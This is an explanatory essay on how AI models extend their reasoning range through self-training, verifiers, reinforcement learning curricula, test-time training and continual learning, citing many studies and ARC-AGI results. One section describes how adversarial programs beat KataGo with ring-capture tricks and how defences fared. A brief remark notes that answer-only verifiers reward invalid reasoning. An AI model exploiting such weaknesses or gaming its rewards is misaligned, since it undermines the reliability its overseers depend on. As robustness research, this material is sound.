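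The transformer's attention limits how far each stage of training can extend the range. At each reasoning step, the model needs to find the next shuffle and the ball's current position. Training concentrates its attention on these two items enough to handle twice as much text, but not far more. Training at the new length then concentrates its attention again. The proof covers a simplified model and training procedure, but it shows that errors do not have to accumulate if each stage produces nearly perfect labels.

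Even with an outside check on the answers, the size of the steps matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) find in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* that going from easy to hard problems helps most when the gaps in difficulty are moderate.

### Starting each round with clean labels

Lee and colleagues' approach to ordinary addition does not work from every starting point. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried the same length filter and one-digit steps on a model of about the same size that had learned sums of 3 to 7 digits and was already accurate at eight. It learned nine-digit sums in the first round, but nothing longer in the next 15. From ten digits onwards, most of its labels were wrong but had the right length, so the filter could not detect them.

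A short calculation shows what a filter has to achieve. Let a be the model's accuracy just past the edge, k the share of right answers that the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Among the labels that remain, the ratio of right to wrong is

[a/(1 − a)] × (k/w).

The vote in the multiplication task raised accuracy from 31% to 93.3%, so it must have kept right answers at about 31 times the rate of wrong ones. A length filter hardly improves the labels when nearly all the wrong answers have the right length, because it keeps right and wrong answers at almost the same rate (k ≈ w).

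Shin and colleagues got much further by building the labels from the model's answers to problems it could already solve. To label 1133 + 2244, for example, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the answers to give 3377. Joining fails if a digit carries from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405, so the program discards such cases. The model reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. The researchers didn't supply answers to the longer sums, but they did supply the rule for joining and knew when it failed.

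The parts must be reliable too, because one wrong part usually makes the whole label wrong. In another task, the model had to find routes through chains of rooms, and the program made the labels by joining the model's routes through single rooms. A model that was right on 99.4% of single rooms reached an average accuracy of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, with the same rule and number of rounds.

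Discarding doubtful cases can also leave gaps in the training data. Shin and colleagues trained a model to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They joined shorter strings and discarded any in which a run might cross the join. The labels were almost all correct, but no remaining string contained a run longer than those in its parts. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any in either part, the model's accuracy was close to zero. Addition did not have this problem, probably because the model could still learn carrying from sums within each block.

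How accurate a model must be at the start depends on the task and on how far beyond its training range it has to go. In reversed addition, Lee and colleagues found that models with less than 98% accuracy one digit past their range became worse when they trained on larger sets of their own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for logic puzzles, where a model needed to solve roughly 30% at the start for the useful signal in its own data to outweigh the noise. The gains were modest. Self-training raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but improved a 4-billion-weight model by 31% relative to its starting accuracy.

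Improving a model over many rounds is harder than improving it once, because every round needs labels that are nearly all correct. This requires either a model that is already highly accurate just beyond the range it has learned, or a filter that removes most of its errors without removing the cases it needs to learn.

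## Extending the range with an outside check

For some tasks, a program outside the model can run code against tests, compare a final number with a known answer, or check a formal proof line by line. This kind of check, called a verifier, filters out wrong answers better than looking at their length or taking a vote among models.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The widely used algorithm GRPO then makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, no reward differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

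Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p. The chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is 0.5 and 57% when p is 0.1, but 8% when p is 0.01 and less than 0.1% when p is 0.0001. The problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

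### Whether training adds ability or sharpens it

If training can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces, it may not add any new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

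Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. For example, if a model solves each of the two problems on a test 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If, after training, it solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 30% but its pass@64 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

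Lucky guesses could inflate a score based on hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's working on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. The gap between the original and trained models also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The trained models' loss of variety did not fully explain the gap, which remained when the researchers made their answers as random as the original model's.

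Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, instead raised pass@k for every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The limit they found therefore applies to learning from a model's own attempts, not to all further training.

Similarly, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

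Other experiments have found new abilities. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks that the original models handled badly. In another experiment, models learned to combine functions in ways that the original models could not. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still under debate.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a fair reply for the benchmarks they used, but it doesn't cover problems that a model solves once in a million attempts. Training that raises the success rate on such a problem to one in two makes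 the model more likely to produce a solution it could already produce, but it also gives the user an ability that no realistic amount of sampling would have provided.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise in this way, because training improves small steps that the model can then combine. Modest improvements in each step can make a practically impossible problem feasible. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. If errors are independent, it will complete the solution about once in 44,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 21% of the time.

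### Training at the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, with 100 million weights each, so that they would know exactly what a model had learned before reinforcement learning.

Their problems were arithmetic stories about things such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A program generated each story from a diagram showing which quantities depend on which, so the researchers could set the exact number of operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the diagram and the final answer was right.

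In pre-training, the model learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could then solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It could also solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to this model with 200,000 problems from one of four bands of difficulty:

- 7 to 10 operations, inside the range of pre-training
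- 9 to 12 operations, across its upper limit
- 11 to 14 operations, just beyond it
- 17 to 20 operations, far beyond it

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, all four versions improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128, which is the sharpening Yue and colleagues described. On harder problems, however, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. The gains extended to longer problems, with 15 to 20 operations. They disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

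Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute tested problems of different difficulty. Standard mathematics and programming tasks are common in pre-training data, so a model may already solve most of the ones within its reach, given enough attempts. Artificial tasks leave more room for improvement. This convincingly explains how both results could occur, and the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. But the models were tiny and the problems all had the same kind of structure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a large commercial model's ability came about this way.

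The practical advice is to train a model at its edge of competence, on problems it usually fails but sometimes solves in many attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest retesting the model as it improves and moving the training problems outwards with the edge. That would be edge learning in the full sense, but their experiment on the four bands made only one such step.

A model also needs some earlier experience of a new setting, though a few simple examples can be enough. In another experiment, pre-training covered one type of story with 2 to 20 operations, but a second type only with two-operation problems, the simplest kind. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally, at every level of difficulty. When the second type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model still failed to transfer its skills to those stories. With 1%, it learned to solve even the 20-operation problems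 of that type, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

Another way to prepare a model is to give it worked solutions to problems at the edge of its range before reinforcement learning begins. With the same total compute, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. More worked solutions and less reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while more reinforcement learning helped on problems with 15 to 20.

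If the verifier checks only the final answer, training rewards a model for reaching the right number by invalid reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward that depended partly on the share of correct steps, which raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. They could check every step because they had the diagram behind each problem, which isn't available for most real problems.

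### Solving a long problem in checked blocks

Checking intermediate results can also make an otherwise hopeless problem solvable. Imagine a problem with 20 blocks, each of which a model solves half the time. If it must solve them all in one attempt, with independent errors, its chance is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. If a verifier can confirm the end of each block, the model can repeat a failed block without starting again. It needs two tries per block on average, so about 40 in all. Even a limit of 11 tries per block leaves less than a 1% chance of getting stuck anywhere.

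Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that a learner can use outside checks to train a model that afterwards solves the whole problem without them. They call this coverage expansion, where coverage is the probability a model gives to correct solutions. The model starts with good coverage of short blocks and almost none of the full problem, and training extends that coverage to the full length.

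Their theorem covers step-by-step calculations in which a fixed but unknown rule combines the current state with the next input to give a new state. Keeping a running total on a clock face is an example: the state is the hour, and each input moves it forward. The method works as follows:

1. Divide a calculation of T steps into blocks of B steps.
2. Let the model guess the state at the end of the first block until the verifier accepts a guess, then start the next block from that state.
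3. Use these states as starting points for short problems, and train the model on them by reinforcement learning.
4. Join the trained model's answers to solve the full calculation.

Errors accumulate when the answers are joined. If the model gets each of 20 blocks wrong with probability e, the full calculation goes wrong with probability at most 20e. To keep this bound below 25%, e must be below 1.25%. Rajaraman and colleagues reach this accuracy by boosting. They train several models in turn, each mainly on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and use the models' most common answer.

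Let 1/C_ans be the lowest probability, over all possible blocks, that the original model reaches the right final state. Let 1/C_seq be the lowest probability that it gets every step of a block right. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of calls to the verifier is at most

d/ε + d(T/B)C_ans + dC_seq,

where ε is the final error rate and d measures how complicated the possible rules are. With 20 blocks and C_ans = 2, the middle term is 40d, which matches the 40 tries in the example. Reinforcement learning on whole problems needs about dC/ε calls, where C is the equivalent of C_seq for the full length. C can be as large as C_seq to the power T/B, so if C_seq is also 2, it can exceed a million.

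The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The rule must be deterministic and the same at every step, and the current state must contain everything relevant about the past. The trained model must also work from the current state alone. This excludes ordinary transformers, which can look back over the whole text, although a state may stand for a fixed-size block of text. The original model needs a reasonable chance of getting each possible block right, because a single block with almost no chance would stop the process. The verifier must be able to check intermediate states as well as the final answer.

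Much of the result depends on this last assumption. A test that only checks whether a finished program runs correctly doesn't help with the first half of the program. A proof may divide into lemmas that a program can check, but somebody first has to find the right lemmas. Rajaraman and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid the exponential scaling for problems with no such structure.

### Models that write their own stepping stones

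When nobody has supplied the easier problems, a model may be able to write them. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights. The researchers collected competition mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each, and set half of them aside for testing.

The researchers then made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher wrote sets of 64 problems with answers, and the student trained on each set for ten short steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems, for which the researchers had the correct answers. The teacher never saw the hard problems. Once the student had improved enough, it became the new starting point.

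Finally, Sundaram and colleagues trained new student models on the most useful of these problems together with the hard ones. On the hard test problems from the MATH benchmark, pass@32 was 9.6% after training on hard problems alone. Adding the teacher's problems raised it by 9.3 percentage points, to about 19%. Training on hard problems alone with four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points. The teacher's problems also raised scores by 6 points on OlympiadBench, which was not used to choose them.

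These gains did extend what the student could learn, but the starting point was not quite zero, because the original model solved a few of the hard problems by luck when the researchers sampled it again. The final scores were also low, and the method took a lot of compute because the teacher's reward required training several students for every set of problems.

Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the teacher's most useful problems. Only 32.8% had a fully correct solution, and 63% made mathematical sense. Their usefulness is surprising, given the damage that wrong labels did in self-training. A likely reason is that the researchers kept only problems that improved results on real ones, so the outside check tested the effect of the training rather than each label.

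A comparison supports this. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers to write problems of moderate difficulty, with no reward for progress on the hard problems. A larger share of these teachers' answers were correct (55%), but their problems were much less varied and helped less. One of the three teachers produced almost no progress. Training a model to be a good teacher also did not make it better than the original model at solving the hard problems.

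Two other experiments suggest that the choice of intermediate problems matters more than having them. In *Question Begets Question* (2026), a model wrote new competition problems based on ones it had attempted 16 times. This helped when it had solved the originals 8 to 15 times, but not when it had solved them only 1 to 7 times. Variations on a hard problem are often harder still, so the model fails every attempt and gets no reward. The best problems for generating new ones may therefore be easier than the best problems to train on.

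In programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) found that training on chains of related easy, medium and hard problems was only mildly better than training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. Keeping some easy problems in training for longer helped the model solve more of the training problems, but didn't always improve its results on other tests. Ordering problems by difficulty can help a little even without a verifier. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, self-training on logic puzzles in order of difficulty gave an average accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 41.2% in mixed order.

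### What self-play missed in Go

The board game Go has an almost ideal verifier, because the rules determine who won. It also has a natural curriculum, because a program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. Self-play took Go programs far beyond the best human players.

It also left a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position, but could not see or change its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

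The attacker played Go badly, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones was open to capture, a danger KataGo failed to detect in time. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness with their own curriculum. A new attacker would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength KataGo, so they started it against an earlier, weaker version that did little or no search. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search. Learning at the edge of its ability worked very well for the attacker because it was practising a kind of play that KataGo's own training had neglected.

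The most likely explanation is that self-play seldom produces these positions. A program that plays only against itself sees only the moves it would choose, and two copies with the same weakness are unlikely to exploit it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider this a likely cause, though they did not measure how often self-play reached such positions. They also tested another explanation, that KataGo's convolutional network judges groups of stones too locally. They trained a Go program of top human strength with a transformer instead, and it had the same weakness.

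KataGo's developer had meanwhile started a small share of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and one of their own, in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In every case, they trained new attackers that won a large share of games:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
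|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42 |
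| Transformer network | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences helped. The program trained for nine rounds usually beat every attacker it had trained against, and one new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 positions per move to 4% at 4,096. But the protection did not extend reliably to variations on the same trick. The programs seemed to learn particular shapes, whereas people who have learned the idea find the differences between these rings unimportant.

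A verifier corrects mistakes only in the situations that training reaches, which is a serious limit. The rules of Go gave KataGo a correct result for every game it played, but after millions of games it still had a weakness that an amateur could understand. The choice of training situations therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing, but over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computing, or training against a varied population of opponents, to expose more of a program's weaknesses before somebody else looks for them.

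## Learning during use: examples in the prompt, training on the test problem, and lasting updates

KataGo lost games because its training had seldom reached certain positions, and it kept making the same mistake until its developer retrained it. A system that adapts while in use could in principle correct such a mistake as soon as it met it. Three forms of adaptation lie between answering with fixed weights and training a new model from the start:

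| Form of adaptation | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in the model's input; the weights stay fixed | Until that text leaves the input |
| Test-time training | Some or all of the weights, through training on the problem at hand | Usually until the problem ends |
| Continual learning | The weights, through training on a stream of new data | Until later updates overwrite it |

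### Examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Models learn how to use such examples during training, so this ability may fail when the examples are of an unfamiliar kind.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained small transformers on sequences of points from linear functions, y = w·x plus noise, and drew every w from a fixed list. There are two good ways to predict the next point. A model can work out which functions on the list fit the examples best and average them:

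ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Or it can ignore the list and fit a new function to the examples by ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs of the examples and y their outputs.

Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, σ is 0.5, and the examples are (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8), which lie on a line of slope 2.4. The first method assigns nearly all the probability to slope 3, because 3 fits the examples better than 1. Ridge regression gives a slope of 2.29. At x = 10, where the true value is 24, the first method predicts 30 and ridge regression predicts 22.9.

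When trained on only a few functions, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. Once the training set contained tens of thousands of functions, they did almost as well as ridge regression on new ones. This is real generalisation, since the first method would still have given a lower error on the training functions. But the new functions were also linear and came from the same distribution as the training functions.

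Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni tested transformers on a new kind of function in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained the models on several families of functions, such as linear functions and sine waves. From a few examples, the models could tell which family a function belonged to and predict it nearly as well as a model trained on that family alone. But the models could not combine two families they knew, and predicted poorly when the examples came from a blend of a linear function and a sine wave in which both mattered.

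Later work suggests that the boundary depends on how varied the training functions are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard and colleagues trained models on functions from only one region of the space of linear functions. The models could learn in context only inside that region when it was small, but across the whole space when it was large enough.

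These transformers were trained on only a few kinds of function, whereas a large language model is trained on a great many kinds of task. It may be able to handle most requests by selecting and combining what it has already learned. The experiments do not show which requests it could not handle this way.

In-context learning also has an advantage over training. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, either trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts or put all the facts in the prompt, then asked about things that followed from them. For example, a model trained on "dogs are a type of mammal" had to list what mammals include. Models usually made such inferences well when the facts were in the prompt, and much less well after training on them.

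Training the model to reason before answering closed part of the gap. The model first learned from another model's examples of recalling and combining facts in a chain of thought, and was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It then did about as well on inferences that joined two trained facts as it did with the facts in the prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that had not been used in the reasoning training. Simple reversals stayed difficult. If the model had learned only to describe a person from their name, it had to name the person from the description by guessing names and checking each one, and its checks were unreliable. Training can therefore store a fact in a form that is hard to use in other ways, even when the model forgets nothing.

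### Training on the test problem

Some problems are so far from the training data that a few examples don't help, or no examples exist. Test-time training changes the weights while the model works on the problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied it to open problems in mathematics, programming and biology, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For each problem, the method starts with an empty solution and repeats these steps 50 times:

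1. Choose eight starting points from the solutions found so far, favouring those with high scores but also some that the model has seldom built on.
2. Have the model write 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in all.
3. Run the code in each attempt and score the result.
4. Train the model to make the best attempts more likely, and add all the attempts to the collection.

The method returns the best of 25,600 solutions. To save computing, it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, which at the size used here have 262,144 entries in total, 1.6% as many.

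Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model on a single problem because, by their account, a hard problem is outside the training distribution and the model's own attempts at it are the most relevant data available. Systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve also build on earlier attempts, but only by putting them in the model's prompt while its weights stay fixed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong aim when only the best attempt counts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise

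J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt and E is the average over attempts. A larger β gives more importance to the highest scores. Imagine a safe approach that always scores 10 and a risky one that scores 11 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The averages are 10 and 0.11. With β = 5, however, J is 50 for the safe approach and about 50.4 for the risky one, so training would favour the approach that can beat 10.

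One of the problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The goal is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that the most common value of a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. For large n, the best human construction reduced this count to 0.380927n, and an earlier AI system reduced it to 0.380924n. Test-time training reached 0.380876n, a gain 16 times as large as the earlier system's. In a competition to write fast code for graphics processors, test-time training produced a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, while the best human entry took 4,531. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

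The method needs a score that distinguishes a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. In training, an attempt with score R has the weight e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR), minus 1. If all attempts score the same, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, as in other reinforcement learning. Running times and numerical bounds provide a graded score, but a proof checker that only accepts or rejects a whole proof does not. Building on earlier solutions helps only if partial progress earns a higher score.

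### ARC-AGI puzzles

Researchers can use the ARC-AGI tests to compare systems that adapt their weights with systems that keep them fixed. François Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very little. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, that demonstrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to another grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Every puzzle has a different rule, but all the rules use simple ideas such as objects, shapes and counting, so the puzzles test new combinations of familiar parts more than wholly new content. Every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two people without special training.

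A small network can train on a single puzzle with only three demonstrations. To get more training data, a program first makes many variants of the puzzle by rotating, mirroring or recolouring all its grids in the same way. The network trains on the demonstrations in every variant, then answers the test grid in each one. The program reverses the changes in these answers and submits the two most common. Before the next puzzle, the network returns to the weights it had before training on this one.

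Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied the amount of test-time training for two small networks on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Raising the number of training examples shown per puzzle from about 15,000 to 300,000, counting repeats, improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six percentage points, but took more than ten times as much computing. They ran each setting only once, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance.

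Both networks could solve some of the puzzles without earlier training on others. VARC, which has 18 million weights, solved at most 40.0% with that training and 35.5% without it. TRM depended on it much more, solving 37.5% with it and 19.6% without it. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It started each puzzle from random weights and never trained on any other puzzle. These three networks must owe much of their success to inductive bias, which comes from their architecture and, for VARC and TRM, the choice of variants. Training on these variants teaches the network that a rule should still work after a rotation or a change of colours.

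The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions also used test-time training. The 2025 winner solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. Each system had to solve 240 hidden puzzles in at most 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026).

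By then, an entry could score very well by adapting through text and code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used an open language model with 176 billion weights. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for the rule, and another step inspected and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

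These results don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the systems also differ in size and prior training. But they show that a large model can get most of the benefit of adaptation without changing its weights. A small network trained only on puzzles probably has few general procedures to select from, so its weights have to change. A large model can already write programs and use the demonstrations to check whether they are right. The high scores also partly reflect familiarity with the format. Chollet and colleagues noted that the 2025 winner had trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and they argued that the reasoning of the leading models at that time still depended on how well their training data covered a subject.

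### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces single puzzles with games that have no stated rules or goal. A system has to discover both by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Scores were very low at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

Part of the problem was that the test software discarded a model's reasoning after every action, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, the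 model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

Later models showed the same effect. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With an adapter from the model's developer, the model also keeps its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal those for the newer models:

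| Model (2026) | Own notes only (%) | Reasoning also kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with notes alone, 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described each unfamiliar game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state.

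Models with fixed weights can thus efficiently learn the rules of an unfamiliar game within a single session. This is much stronger evidence for in-context learning than one would expect from the experiments with linear functions and sine waves. The findings are compatible because the games use only basic ideas about objects and space, and a model that can write logical rules can choose from a very large family of functions.

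In another approach, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. This score is somewhat inflated because Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and the higher score counted.

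### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

None of these systems keeps what it learned about a game in its weights after the session. Continual learning would make that knowledge last, but training a network on something new usually damages what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting happens because different tasks share weights. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. It correctly answers 2 to the old input, (1, 1). The right answer to a new input, (1, 0), is 3. Training on the new input alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The model now answers 4 to the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, so the model has enough capacity, but the new example provides no information about w₂. Domingos's formula describes the same effect in large networks, where correcting the output at one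 input shifts the output at every other input that depends on the same weights.

Training on old and new examples together avoids the problem. For example, Chaudhry and colleagues mixed Gemini's original training data with new facts to protect its existing abilities. This takes a lot of training if the model has a lot to preserve, and it requires access to the old data.

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. With one common training method, the network's accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the same as a linear network's. Over time, many units stopped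 responding to any input and the weights grew large. Resetting a small number of little-used units at each step preserved the ability to learn. Edge learning consists of many rounds of training, so it is exposed to both problems.

How much a language model forgets depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it to repeat its own successful attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities far better.

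The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those it would originally have given. Suppose that two answers to a question are both right, and that the model originally gives the first with probability 10% and the second with probability 1%. Reinforcement learning encounters the first ten times as often and mostly strengthens it. Supervised training on the second answer forces a larger change. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

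KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ gives the original probabilities and π the new ones. It is 4.6 if the model always gives the second answer, but only 2.2 if it always answers correctly and keeps the original ratio of ten to one.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network that was shown a picture of a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). When they used supervised training on the correct answers closest to the network's original ones, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original answers, which supervised training can also do.

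*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns the temporary adaptation of in-context learning into a lasting one. One copy of a model is given a worked example in its prompt, and a second copy, without the example, learns to match the first on answers that the second wrote itself. A model trained this way learned several skills one after another, with much less forgetting than under ordinary supervised training.

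### Where deployed systems stand

Companies have mostly avoided lasting updates during use. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, developers froze the weights of their leading models at release, so feedback in a conversation did not change them. A chatbot that seemed to remember a user was looking up stored notes. Freezing the weights prevents users from teaching a model bad behaviour.

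Developers update models between releases by mixing new data with old or by adding LoRA weights for a particular purpose. In more ambitious designs, the network updates itself. Google's Titans keeps the main model fixed and adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when the input is unexpected. Nested Learning, also from Google, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, so that new information does not immediately overwrite the old. A model built this way, called HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several tests, but its largest version had only 1.3 billion weights.

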